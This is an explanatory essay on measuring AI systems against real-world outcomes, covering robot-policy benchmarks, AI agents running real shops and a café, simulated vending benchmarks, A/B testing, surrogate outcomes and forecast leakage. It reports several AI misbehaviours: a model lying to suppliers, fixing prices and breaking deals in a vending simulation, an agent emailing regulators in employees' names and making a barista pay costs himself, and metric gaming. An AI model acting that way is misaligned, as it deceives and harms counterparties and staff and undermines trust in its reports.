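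The 42 simulated tasks in Chen and colleagues' benchmark are much harder. *XPolicyLab* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 the best policy completed 14.88% of its attempts at them and the second-best 13.93%. Even with the 2,100 attempts each policy gets in a standard evaluation, this difference could still be due to chance. The robots may have made partial progress in the attempts they didn't complete, but the low completion rates suggest that general-purpose policies are far from reliable even without the complications of real hardware.

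Chen and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark's 18 real tasks different from the simulated ones, to test for problems that simulation misses, such as unstable contact and imprecise movements. But because the tasks differ, a low real score could reflect either harder tasks or an unrealistic simulator. Measuring the simulator's error requires running the same task in simulation and on a physical robot.

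### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Badithela and colleagues do exactly that with a method called prediction-powered inference. A team runs a policy in many simulated scenes, picks a small random sample of those scenes, and reproduces them with a real robot. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real success rate is

average result in the large simulation + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials

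Suppose a table-clearing policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated runs. The team then tests it in 50 more scenes, both in simulation and in reality, and it succeeds in 68% of the simulated trials and 52% of the real ones. The simulated rate is 16 percentage points too high in these scenes, so the estimated real success rate is 0.70 + (0.52 − 0.68) = 0.54.

The estimate is two points higher than the real result because the 50 paired scenes seem to have been slightly harder than average. In simulation, the policy succeeded on 68% of them, compared with 70% of the large sample. The estimate uses the real trials to correct for the simulator overstating the success rate, and the large simulated sample to correct for an unlucky selection of scenes.

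Whether this saves any real trials depends on how often the real and simulated results agree in the same scene. In the example, the policy succeeded in 26 of the 50 real trials and 34 of the 50 paired simulated trials, so at least eight pairs must disagree. If exactly eight do, the standard error of the combined estimate is 5.4 percentage points. With the 50 real trials alone, it would be 7.1 points, and matching the combined method would take about 86 real trials.

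But the same totals could arise if real and simulated successes were unrelated. About 25 of the pairs would then disagree, and the standard error would rise to 9.8 points, so the team would have been better off ignoring the simulator. With these numbers, the simulation helps if 12 or fewer pairs disagree and hurts if 14 or more do.

A simulator can therefore rank policies perfectly without showing whether the 50 real scenes happened to be hard. This would happen if the simulator matched every policy's average success rate but had policies fail in different scenes than in reality. Jeon and colleagues' correlation of 0.989 compares averages across policies, so it doesn't measure whether simulated and real results agree scene by scene.

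Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer physical trials in their experiments to get similarly precise results. At that rate, 350 trials would drop to roughly 260 to 280. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. To limit the effect of an inaccurate simulator, they offer a version that combines the corrected estimate with one based only on real trials.

The method gives valid confidence intervals even if the simulator is inaccurate, although they may be very wide. It assumes that the scenes are a random sample of the conditions that matter. If a team samples only from tidy laboratory kitchens, the correction can't account for a toddler pulling at the tablecloth. The team also needs new paired trials for each policy, because a simulator may overestimate one policy's performance and underestimate another's.

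### Failures too rare to test for

Even hundreds of successful trials provide little evidence about rare failures. As with the auditor's 59 samples, n independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a day of 850 perfect trials, the failure rate could still be about 0.35%. At that rate, a robot that cleared a family's table three times a day could break something about four times a year.

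Correcting simulation results with paired trials doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. Fifty real trials will almost certainly not include a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts, so they can't show whether the simulator has its frequency right. Badithela and colleagues mention earlier work on self-driving cars that used importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then gives them less weight. The weights depend on how common each situation is in reality, which is difficult to model accurately.

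A 2016 calculation by RAND, a research institute, found that self-driving cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The figure follows from the same rule, since American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

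Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Cars ten times safer would still have about a 26% chance of failing, so a failed test doesn't show that the cars are dangerous.

Companies that run driverless taxis, such as Waymo, can learn more quickly from injury crashes, which are much more common than deaths. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, three million miles without one would support the same kind of conclusion about injuries. But injuries are only a proxy for deaths. A car that avoids nearly all minor collisions but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while driving fast could have a high fatality rate despite few injury crashes.

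Mileage is evidence about the software version that drove those miles. A company that updates its software every month has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one before it can count the earlier miles, and regulators who grant permits have to decide whether to accept that argument. Household robots have the same problem. If a robot clears the table for a year without breaking a glass, that is reassuring evidence about the policy it used that year, but an update could change how it grips a glass.

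## AI agents running real businesses

When an agent runs a business, customers evaluate its work by choosing whether to buy, and the accounts show the combined result. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has put agents in charge of an office shop, a boutique and a café. These businesses have real customers and can run out of money, but there are only a few of them, and people have repeatedly helped, tricked and reconfigured the agents.

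### Project Vend

The first shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it for about a month in spring 2025. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees writing on Slack. Andon Labs stood in for real wholesalers without telling Claudius, and its staff restocked the fridge.

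The shop lost money. One employee's request for a tungsten cube started a craze for metal cubes, and the shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of them and priced them below cost. Claudius also passed up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when the six-pack cost $15 online. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. On an item that costs the shop $8 and sells for $10, that discount turns a $2 profit into a 50-cent loss.

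Customers told Claudius about some of these mistakes, so it didn't have to wait for the accounts to reveal them. When one customer questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Faster feedback would not have helped much, because Claudius didn't retain what it had learned.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius got a system for customer records, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became the business's chief executive, and a third, Clothius, designed and sold branded merchandise. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London.

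Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes to be a simple rule that Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Its quotes then had higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic.

The chief executive, Seymour, was much less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused over 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it added little as a check, just as taking a vote among copies of one model judge adds little.

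No one can tell how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same months, and employees were also getting tired of pressing Claudius for deals. The expansion would also have made loss-making weeks rarer if the average machine was already profitable. For example, if one machine's weekly profit averages $50 with a standard deviation of $100, it loses money in about 31% of weeks, but four independent machines like it have a combined loss in only 16%.

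The results also depended on who the customers were. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both phases' setups in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent there started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters also talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporters were trying to break it, so the loss is weak evidence of how the agent would do in an ordinary office. But it shows that an agent can look profitable mainly because nobody is trying to exploit it.

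### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. The shop sells candles, books, prints and games.

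The store's rent is $7,500 a month, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). That is $270,000 over three years. Luna's whole budget would cover just over 13 months of rent, leaving nothing for stock or wages.

Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day, or $15,000 a month, to break even. Rent takes half of that. Two full-time workers at, say, $20 an hour would cost about $6,900, which leaves less than $600 for everything else. The $500 therefore makes sense only as earnings after paying for the goods, unless someone else pays the wages. If goods cost half their sale price, the shop needs about $1,000 of sales a day.

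Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders called that unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reported in April that the shop had lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. By mid-August it had still not made a profit. In September, an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot wrote that the original $100,000 was "now down to $60,000" and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

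The $40,000 drop probably understates what the shop has cost. Between the April and September reports, the balance fell by about $27,000, or less than $6,000 a month, which wouldn't cover the rent. A reporter found no other customers there on a sunny afternoon, so sales seem unlikely to have covered the rest. Andon Labs may well be paying some of the bills, such as wages, from its own accounts. One can't calculate the shop's profit or loss from the balance without knowing which costs come out of the $100,000.

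### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. Mona handles hiring and stock, while human baristas make and serve the coffee.

Reports on the café's finances seem to contradict each other. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* bases its headline on earnings of 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in two weeks. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, which used Associated Press reporting from May, reports sales of more than $5,700 since the opening, but less than $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000.

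Both figures can be accurate, because the first counts only sales and the second also reflects what the café spent. At 44,000 kronor in two weeks, the café took about 3,100 kronor a day. That fits the 50 to 80 daily customers that Nova News reported in *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, if each spent about $4 to $7. The balance had fallen by more than $16,000. If the sales money went into the same account, total spending was nearly $22,000. Much of this went on one-time set-up costs, so the fall in the balance isn't necessarily a typical monthly loss.

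By June the balance had fallen further. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that a screen on the café's wall showed Mona had turned 300,000 kronor into 18,486 since 15 March, a loss of 93.8%. That period includes a month of spending before the café opened, when it had no sales. The reported starting amounts also don't match, since $21,000 is well short of 300,000 kronor. Andon Labs may have added money in between, or the reports may have counted the original budget differently. Added money would make the later loss look larger even if the café had performed no worse.

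### The simulated vending machine

Andon Labs also tests agents in simulation. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the second version added failed deliveries, suppliers who try to cheat and customers who demand refunds.

A formula determines how much the machine sells. In the original version of the benchmark, a language model gave each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a sensitivity to price. The program then adjusted each day's sales for the price charged, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, and added random variation.

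Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and sells 10 a day at $2, and each 20-cent increase in price cuts sales by one a day. At $2.50 it sells 7.5 a day on average, and daily profit rises from $10 to $11.25, the highest possible. An agent can learn a formula like this by trial and error, but real demand can depend on things the formula leaves out. In Anthropic's office, the agent Claudius kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take one for free.

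Agents' scores are rising but still low. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. The highest score reported this summer came from a competitive version, in which several agents run rival machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, with an average balance of $11,182. This is about 18% of the human estimate, though competition may make the comparison unfair to the agents.

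Claude Opus 5's methods make its top score in a vending machine simulation a doubtful measure of how well it would run a real business. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it lied to suppliers, made price-fixing agreements and broke 11 agreements in total, far more than its rivals. In a real market, price-fixing is illegal, and suppliers who catch a customer lying can stop selling to it. A simulator that leaves out these consequences rewards agents for behaviour that could ruin a real company.

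There is little evidence so far on whether simulated profit predicts real profit. Futurism contrasted the newsroom failure with the simulated success of Claude Opus 4.6, but the newsroom machine ran on an earlier model, and its customers were trying to bankrupt it. Claudius did better in the office with newer models, which also tend to do better in simulation, but it got new tools at the same time. Andon Market and the café are even harder to compare with the benchmark, because they involve scheduling staff, which running a vending machine doesn't.

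As with robot simulators, a proper test would run the same agents in simulation and in the real world. Andon Labs could give five models similar vending machines in similar offices, rotate the models between sites, and check whether they ranked the same as in simulation. Five models would be a small sample, but there is no clean comparison yet.

### What one shop's profit can show

A loss at Andon Market doesn't show that Luna is worse than a human manager, because nobody knows what a human would have earned there. New shops often lose money in their first months. Andon Labs also chose the location and agreed to the rent before Luna made any decisions, and even a very good manager might not sell enough candles to pay the rent of $7,500 a month.

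Novelty distorts the results too. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) predicted that most of the shop's revenue would come from AI-obsessed tourists who come to document it and perhaps buy a souvenir. If so, some early sales reflect interest in AI rather than in the goods, and will shrink once such shops are common. Novelty can also reduce sales. Customers at Andon Market have to order from Luna over a corded telephone. When the SFGate reporter asked for an Olipop soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops, and the clerk at the counter wasn't allowed to take the money.

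People also prevent losses the agent would otherwise make. In the office, an employee stopped Claudius and Seymour from agreeing to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius never had direct access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase. At Andon Market, people handle staff pay when Luna cancels a shift. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot, that it is "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, so if the shop ever makes a profit, it will be partly due to his work.

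Changes to the agent also make results harder to attribute. The second phase of Project Vend used two models, and its tools kept changing, so its profits can't be credited to any one agent. If Andon Labs gives Luna a new model next spring and sales rise, the cause could be the model, the season or the reputation the business has built over a year.

A company with many similar machines could run a better test by randomly assigning some to agents and the rest to human managers, as in randomised product experiments. If monthly profit varies between machines with a standard deviation of $200, detecting a $50 difference with 80% probability takes about 250 machines in each group, so one boutique and one café are far too few.

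### Failures that appear in days and failures that take months

Although the accounts are hard to interpret, many individual mistakes are not.

| Failure | When people could see it | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them for sale | On delivery | A one-off cost |
| Luna forgot to schedule staff, and the shop closed for three days | The same day | Three days of lost sales |
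| Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove | On delivery | A one-off cost |
| A worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts | After a few shifts | Hard to separate from other losses |
| Luna stocked goods that few people seem to want | After months of sales | Possibly much of the loss |
| Mona emailed city regulators in two employees' names | When someone read the emails | None, unless the city acts |

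Failures that show up quickly are the easiest to fix. Anyone with common sense can see that an order for 120 eggs is a mistake without looking at the accounts, and a rule that checks large orders against the café's equipment could prevent it. According to the café's own account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches when fresh ones spoiled too fast, and the baristas began displaying its odd purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. The shelf gives faster and clearer feedback than profit does, provided someone tells Mona what is on it.

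The case of the late worker shows that a failure can be visible for months without the agent acting on it. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. The agent issued warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further until Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. A program that counted late arrivals would have caught the problem much sooner.

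Poor strategy is harder to detect. Odd shops sometimes find loyal customers, so Luna's stock could still sell even if many visitors agree with the SFGate reporter who compared it to white-elephant gifts. To tell whether the product range is the problem, Luna would have to change it and see what happened to sales. If each change needed two months, Luna could try only about 18 during the lease, and its $100,000 might run out before then. A busy December or a burst of press coverage could also hide the effect of any change.

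Profit can also go up when an agent behaves badly. Nova News reports that Mona regularly asked a barista to pay for purchases himself, which keeps the café's balance higher at least until he gets his money back. He also said Mona messaged him at all hours of the night and forgot his holiday requests. None of this appears as a loss in the accounts unless he resigns. In its headline, SFist accused Luna of paying women less, which would also save money, though with so few employees a pay gap could have other explanations.

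Andon Labs' founders say that the businesses are meant to reveal such problems. According to NDTV, they wanted to see what happens when an AI manages people before this potentially becomes normal. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said that examining problems like the barista's was part of the experiment, and that the lab would have stepped in if Mona had offered a poor salary. Fortune (2026) reports that the lab formally employs Andon Market's workers and guarantees their pay. Petersson told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the dismissed worker much sooner, so the agent's weakness was that it forgot things, not that it was ruthless.

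This is a good answer to the complaint that the shops lose money. Even without a control group, a single email in an employee's name proves that an agent with these tools may impersonate people. But it doesn't show how often agents do this, or whether human managers make as many mistakes of other kinds. Funny mistakes are also more likely to become news than dull mistakes or competent work.

The lab also benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, argues that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing its owner. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent platform on which other people can run their own businesses. This commercial interest may affect which experiments the lab runs and how it presents them, but a company selling such a platform has little reason to invent the failures it reports.

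A full record of who decided what would make the experiments much more informative. When someone online asked for logs separating Luna's decisions from people's, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, replied that Luna made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and took problems such as broken tools to a "Board". Luna forgot its own attendance policy, so it isn't a reliable source for that count. If Pion's users logged every human intervention and its cost, researchers could estimate how often agents need human help across many businesses, even where profits are too noisy to compare.

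## Product experiments and outcomes that arrive late

A shop can't tell from its accounts what it would have earned if it had made different decisions. A company with many customers can find out by running an A/B test, in which it randomly assigns each customer to the current version of a product or a changed one and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, seasons, competitors and advertising affect both groups alike.

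A randomized test makes the pricing change much easier to judge. Detecting a 2% gain by comparing each year's revenue with the previous year's could take about a hundred years. Suppose the company instead randomly assigns each new subscriber the old or the new price, and yearly revenue per subscriber has a standard deviation equal to its mean. With about 39,000 subscribers in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference. The test removes most of the noise, but the company still has to wait a year for the result.

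### How often product changes work

Most A/B tests use outcomes that arrive within days. A 2013 account of experiments at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, describes starting with a small experiment and then expanding it to about 10% of users, and gives an example that ran for two weeks. It was not uncommon for an experiment to accidentally raise or lower revenue by 1%.

Ron Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft, and his colleagues popularised the finding that most proposed changes fail these tests. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) summarises the figures. About 70% of promising ideas did not improve the metric they were designed to improve, and the failure rate was 80–90% in well-optimised systems. People had already judged these ideas worth building, so the figures also measure how poorly people predict what customers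 will respond to.

People underrate good ideas too. In *Introduction and Motivation*, Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a simple change to Bing that sat untested for months. When it was tested, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience.

An agent that proposes product changes needs to run many tests if its ideas are no better than these. If one idea in ten works, the agent must test 22 ideas for a 90% chance of trying at least one good one. At two weeks per test, that takes 44 weeks if the tests run one at a time. A large website can run many tests at once, but a small business may not have enough customers for even one.

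Low success rates also make a winning result less trustworthy, just as a larger share of the candidates an evaluator accepts are bad when good ones are rare. If one idea in ten works, and tests detect 80% of real improvements but also show an improvement for 2.5% of the ideas that do nothing, about 22% of the winners will be false. It is therefore worth repeating an experiment that produces a surprising win, as Bing did several times with the $100 million experiment.

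### The bug that raised revenue

Even in a valid experiment, metrics can improve when the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that made Bing show one group of users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because users had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better next to bad results.

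Both numbers were important company metrics, and both measured real changes in behaviour. An agent that was told to maximise either of them would have had reason to keep the bug. To see what went wrong, one can split the number of queries into two parts:

queries per user = sessions per user × queries per session

Worse search results can increase a user's queries at first and reduce them later. A user who visits a search engine ten times a month and makes two queries per visit makes 20 queries. If worse results raise that to 2.2 queries per visit, the total rises to 22. If the user then gets annoyed and visits only nine times a month, the total falls to 19.8. More sessions are usually a good sign, but more queries per session may just mean the search engine is failing. HackerNoon's *An interview with Ronny Kohavi on trustworthy experiments* describes sessions per user as Bing's main metric.

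That metric is harder to game but also harder to move. People take time to change a habit, so a two-week test may miss the damage. Pop-up ads at Amazon raised short-term revenue in A/B tests, and they stayed up for months before the company could show that they were hurting long-term revenue.

### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers faced the problem of late outcomes long before web companies did, since a trial that measures survival can take years. They often use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement such as tumour size, to estimate a treatment's effect on a later outcome such as survival. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice stated a condition under which this works. Among people with the same surrogate value, knowing who received the treatment must not help predict the later outcome. In other words, the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome.

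A single measurement seldom meets that condition. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction of the later outcome. If S stands for the early measurements, X for what was known about each person beforehand and Y for the later outcome, the index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average later outcome among people with early measurements s and background x. Researchers estimate it from older data that include the later outcome. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment, and the estimated long-term effect is

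average index in the treated group − average index in the control group

Suppose that in older records, each extra dollar a subscriber pays in the first quarter predicts $2.50 more over the year, and still being subscribed after three months predicts another $60. In an A/B test, a new price raises first-quarter revenue by $4 per subscriber and lowers the share who stay by five percentage points. The estimated effect on yearly revenue per subscriber is 2.5 × $4 − 0.05 × $60 = $7. Multiplying the first quarter's gain by four would give $16.

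The method relies on three assumptions. Treatment must be assigned at random, or as good as random after adjusting for background characteristics. Prentice's condition must hold. And the early measurements must predict the later outcome the same way in the old data and the new experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. They prove that these assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the later outcome.

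Prentice's condition is doubtful for the price change because, of two subscribers with identical records for three months, the one who pays more may be more likely to leave at renewal. Athey and colleagues show how to bound the resulting error. If the new price changes yearly revenue by at most $5 in either direction among subscribers with the same early record, the $7 estimate is off by at most $5. The company still has to justify the $5 limit from outside knowledge.

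Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over 36 quarters of follow-up, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term Riverside results and built an index from 13,725 people in three other places, using early employment, earnings and welfare payments.

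| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 (0.3) |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 (0.6) |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 (0.7) |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 (0.9) |

Extrapolating from the first six quarters would have given an estimate nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's benefits faded. The index came very close to the true effect after a year and a half, which would have saved seven and a half years of waiting. Riverside emphasised taking any job quickly, while the other sites focused more on training, so this was a fairly demanding test of comparability.

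But the index was badly wrong after one quarter, when its standard error was smallest. The standard error measures only sampling error, not error from invalid surrogates. Somebody using the method in 1990 could not have known that six quarters were enough and one was not. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. That could work for job training, where similar programmes recur, but a company with a new kind of product has no past customers to learn an index from.

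### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

The standard warning comes from heart medicine. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

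Irregular beats did correlate with death, but the drugs also affected the heart in ways this measurement missed, so Prentice's condition failed. A surrogate index fitted to untreated patients would have predicted fewer deaths, and a larger dataset would only have made that prediction more precise. An agent that lowers prices to reduce cancellations could make the same mistake if customers who stay for a discount are worth less than those who used to stay without one.

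Large platforms are better placed than those doctors were, because they can check a surrogate against hundreds of their own past experiments. At Netflix, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data from 200 A/B tests to predict effects at day 63, and reached the same statistical conclusion as the direct measurement about 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but high agreement is easy to reach when most tests show no clear effect. If 90 of 100 tests have no clear effect at either date and the surrogate detects only five of the ten real effects, the two methods still agree 95% of the time.

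Tripuraneni and colleagues (2023), at Google, use past experiments to decide how much weight to give each short-term metric in a proxy for the long-term goal. The best weights depend on the size of the new experiment. In a small test, a metric with little noise can be more useful than a noisy one that tracks the long-term goal more closely. An agent that runs small tests for a small business may therefore need different proxies from those that work at a large company.

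### AI advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs

Researchers can also use randomisation to test the adviser rather than each piece of advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave 322 of them a GPT-4 business assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the other 318 an online training guide. The owners worked in food, clothing, farming and other sectors. They reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the assistant arrived and four afterwards.

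The assistant had no clear effect on average. Monthly revenue after the rollout averaged 54,832 Kenyan shillings with the assistant and 51,392 without it, but monthly profit was almost the same in both groups and weekly revenue was slightly lower with the assistant. These businesses vary so much that one round of surveys could reliably detect a difference in monthly revenue only if it was about 25% or more. Repeated surveys and adjustment for earlier results make smaller differences detectable, but the trial could still easily have missed an average gain of a few percent.

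Otis and colleagues found that businesses whose earlier performance was in the bottom half did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those in the top half may have done over 15% better. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value is 0.02 for the harm to the weaker half and 0.09 for the benefit to the stronger half. The difference between the halves also has a p-value of 0.02. The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit, but the researchers' article for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), presents both without qualification.

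Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, according to the researchers, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker performers more often followed generic suggestions to cut prices or buy advertising, which raised costs or reduced margins without bringing in enough customers. Among stronger performers, an internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

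If this explanation is right, the entrepreneurs acted as evaluators, and the weaker ones accepted too many bad ideas. The explanation is less certain than the split itself. The researchers also used surveys to measure seven possible mechanisms, including management practices and innovation, and none showed a significant effect after correction.

The last surveys took place less than three months after the final pre-rollout survey, so the trial may have missed benefits that take longer to appear, and price cuts may have looked worse than they would after a year. A newer model than GPT-4 might give less generic advice, but it would take another trial to find out whether profits improve.

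Narrower uses of AI have done better in trials that measured sales. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran randomised experiments at a large cross-border online retailer, adding generative AI to seven customer-facing tasks. Sales rose by 0% to 16.3%, depending on the task. The retailer chose where to use AI and could compare sales across very many customers, so these results support using AI within a business that measures its outcomes well more than they support having AI set the strategy.

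### Simulated customers

If language models could stand in for customers, a company could test a change in an afternoon. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) tried this at Amazon with 67 past tests of marketing material. For each test, they matched 1,000 simulated customers to real participants and gave a general-purpose model each customer's profile. Every simulated customer saw both versions in random order and decided whether to click.

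The simulation predicted the right direction in 70% of the tests, but always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time. The past results were so noisy that rerunning the same experiment with real customers would reproduce the direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation captured anything specific to individual tests, partly because it tended to predict improvements and most of the historical effects were positive.

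The simulation's results, sorted into launch, don't launch and inconclusive, matched the real decision 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The simulation also greatly exaggerated the effects, because simulated customers reacted more decisively to small changes than real customers do.

Hut and Masoero reduced the exaggeration by comparing simulated clicks with real ones from before each experiment and fitting a correction. On 16 of the tests, this cut the squared error about 77-fold. But if each simulated customer either clicks or doesn't, the correction multiplies the predicted effect by a constant, which can shrink an exaggerated effect but can't fix a wrong direction. Because most real effects were small, predicting no effect every time would also have avoided most of the original error.

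The errors don't always go in the same direction. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used a model to predict click rates in headline tests from the news site Upworthy. In 417 tests that compared a question headline with a non-question headline, questions lowered the real click rate by 0.116 percentage points on average, and the model's predictions recovered only 39% of that effect.

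Persson and colleagues at Spotify treat the model's answer as a surrogate outcome and use human data to learn how to convert it into a real click rate. Their two best corrections recovered 62% and 68% of the effect. They describe this as closing the gap, but the data show only that the remaining gap could be due to chance. The result is also an average over hundreds of headlines, so it doesn't show that the model can pick the better headline in any one test.

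Using simulated answers as surrogates requires the same assumptions as the medical case. Persson and colleagues call testing on people "correct by design" and testing on models "correct only by assumption". For example, a correction learned from old headlines works only if the model's errors stay the same for new ones. In one of their computer simulations, a correction fitted to two earlier treatments underestimated the effect of a new treatment by about a fifth, because part of that effect never appeared in the model's answers.

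For the pricing change, simulated subscribers would also have to predict their own cancellations months ahead. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites work in which simulated customers voiced only half the resistance of real people who didn't buy. A company could reasonably use such simulations to find confusing wording before a test. Using them to reject ideas would be risky, because the rejected ideas would never reach real customers and nobody would discover which rejections were mistakes.

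### Forecasts and leakage

A model can also forecast a business result directly. Testing such forecasts properly requires waiting for the outcome, so researchers often use backtests, which ask about past events as though they hadn't happened yet. Backtests risk leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) gives the example of a model that associates "Enron" with "bankrupt". If that model is asked to judge Enron's prospects using only what investors knew in 2000, it may draw on what it has learned about the later bankruptcy.

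Suppose a model forecasts whether each of 100 past start-ups survived. If its training data revealed 40 of the outcomes and it is right about 60% of the others, it scores 76%, but it would score 60% on new start-ups. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines leakage as the average amount by which a backtest understates the error the model would make with legitimate information. It separates questions by whether their answers became known before or after the model's training cutoff, and adjusts for difficulty because the later questions may be harder.

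Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a chosen date doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. Researchers can instead train a model only on text from before that date, as *Time Machine GPT* did, but then they aren't testing the model a company would use.

Leakage can also come from the questions and the search tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that researchers often write questions from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. A question about whether a particular café will close is more likely to exist if the café closed, so a forecaster can score better by guessing that the event happened. Restricting a search engine to old pages doesn't fully prevent leakage, because later events can affect which old pages it returns.

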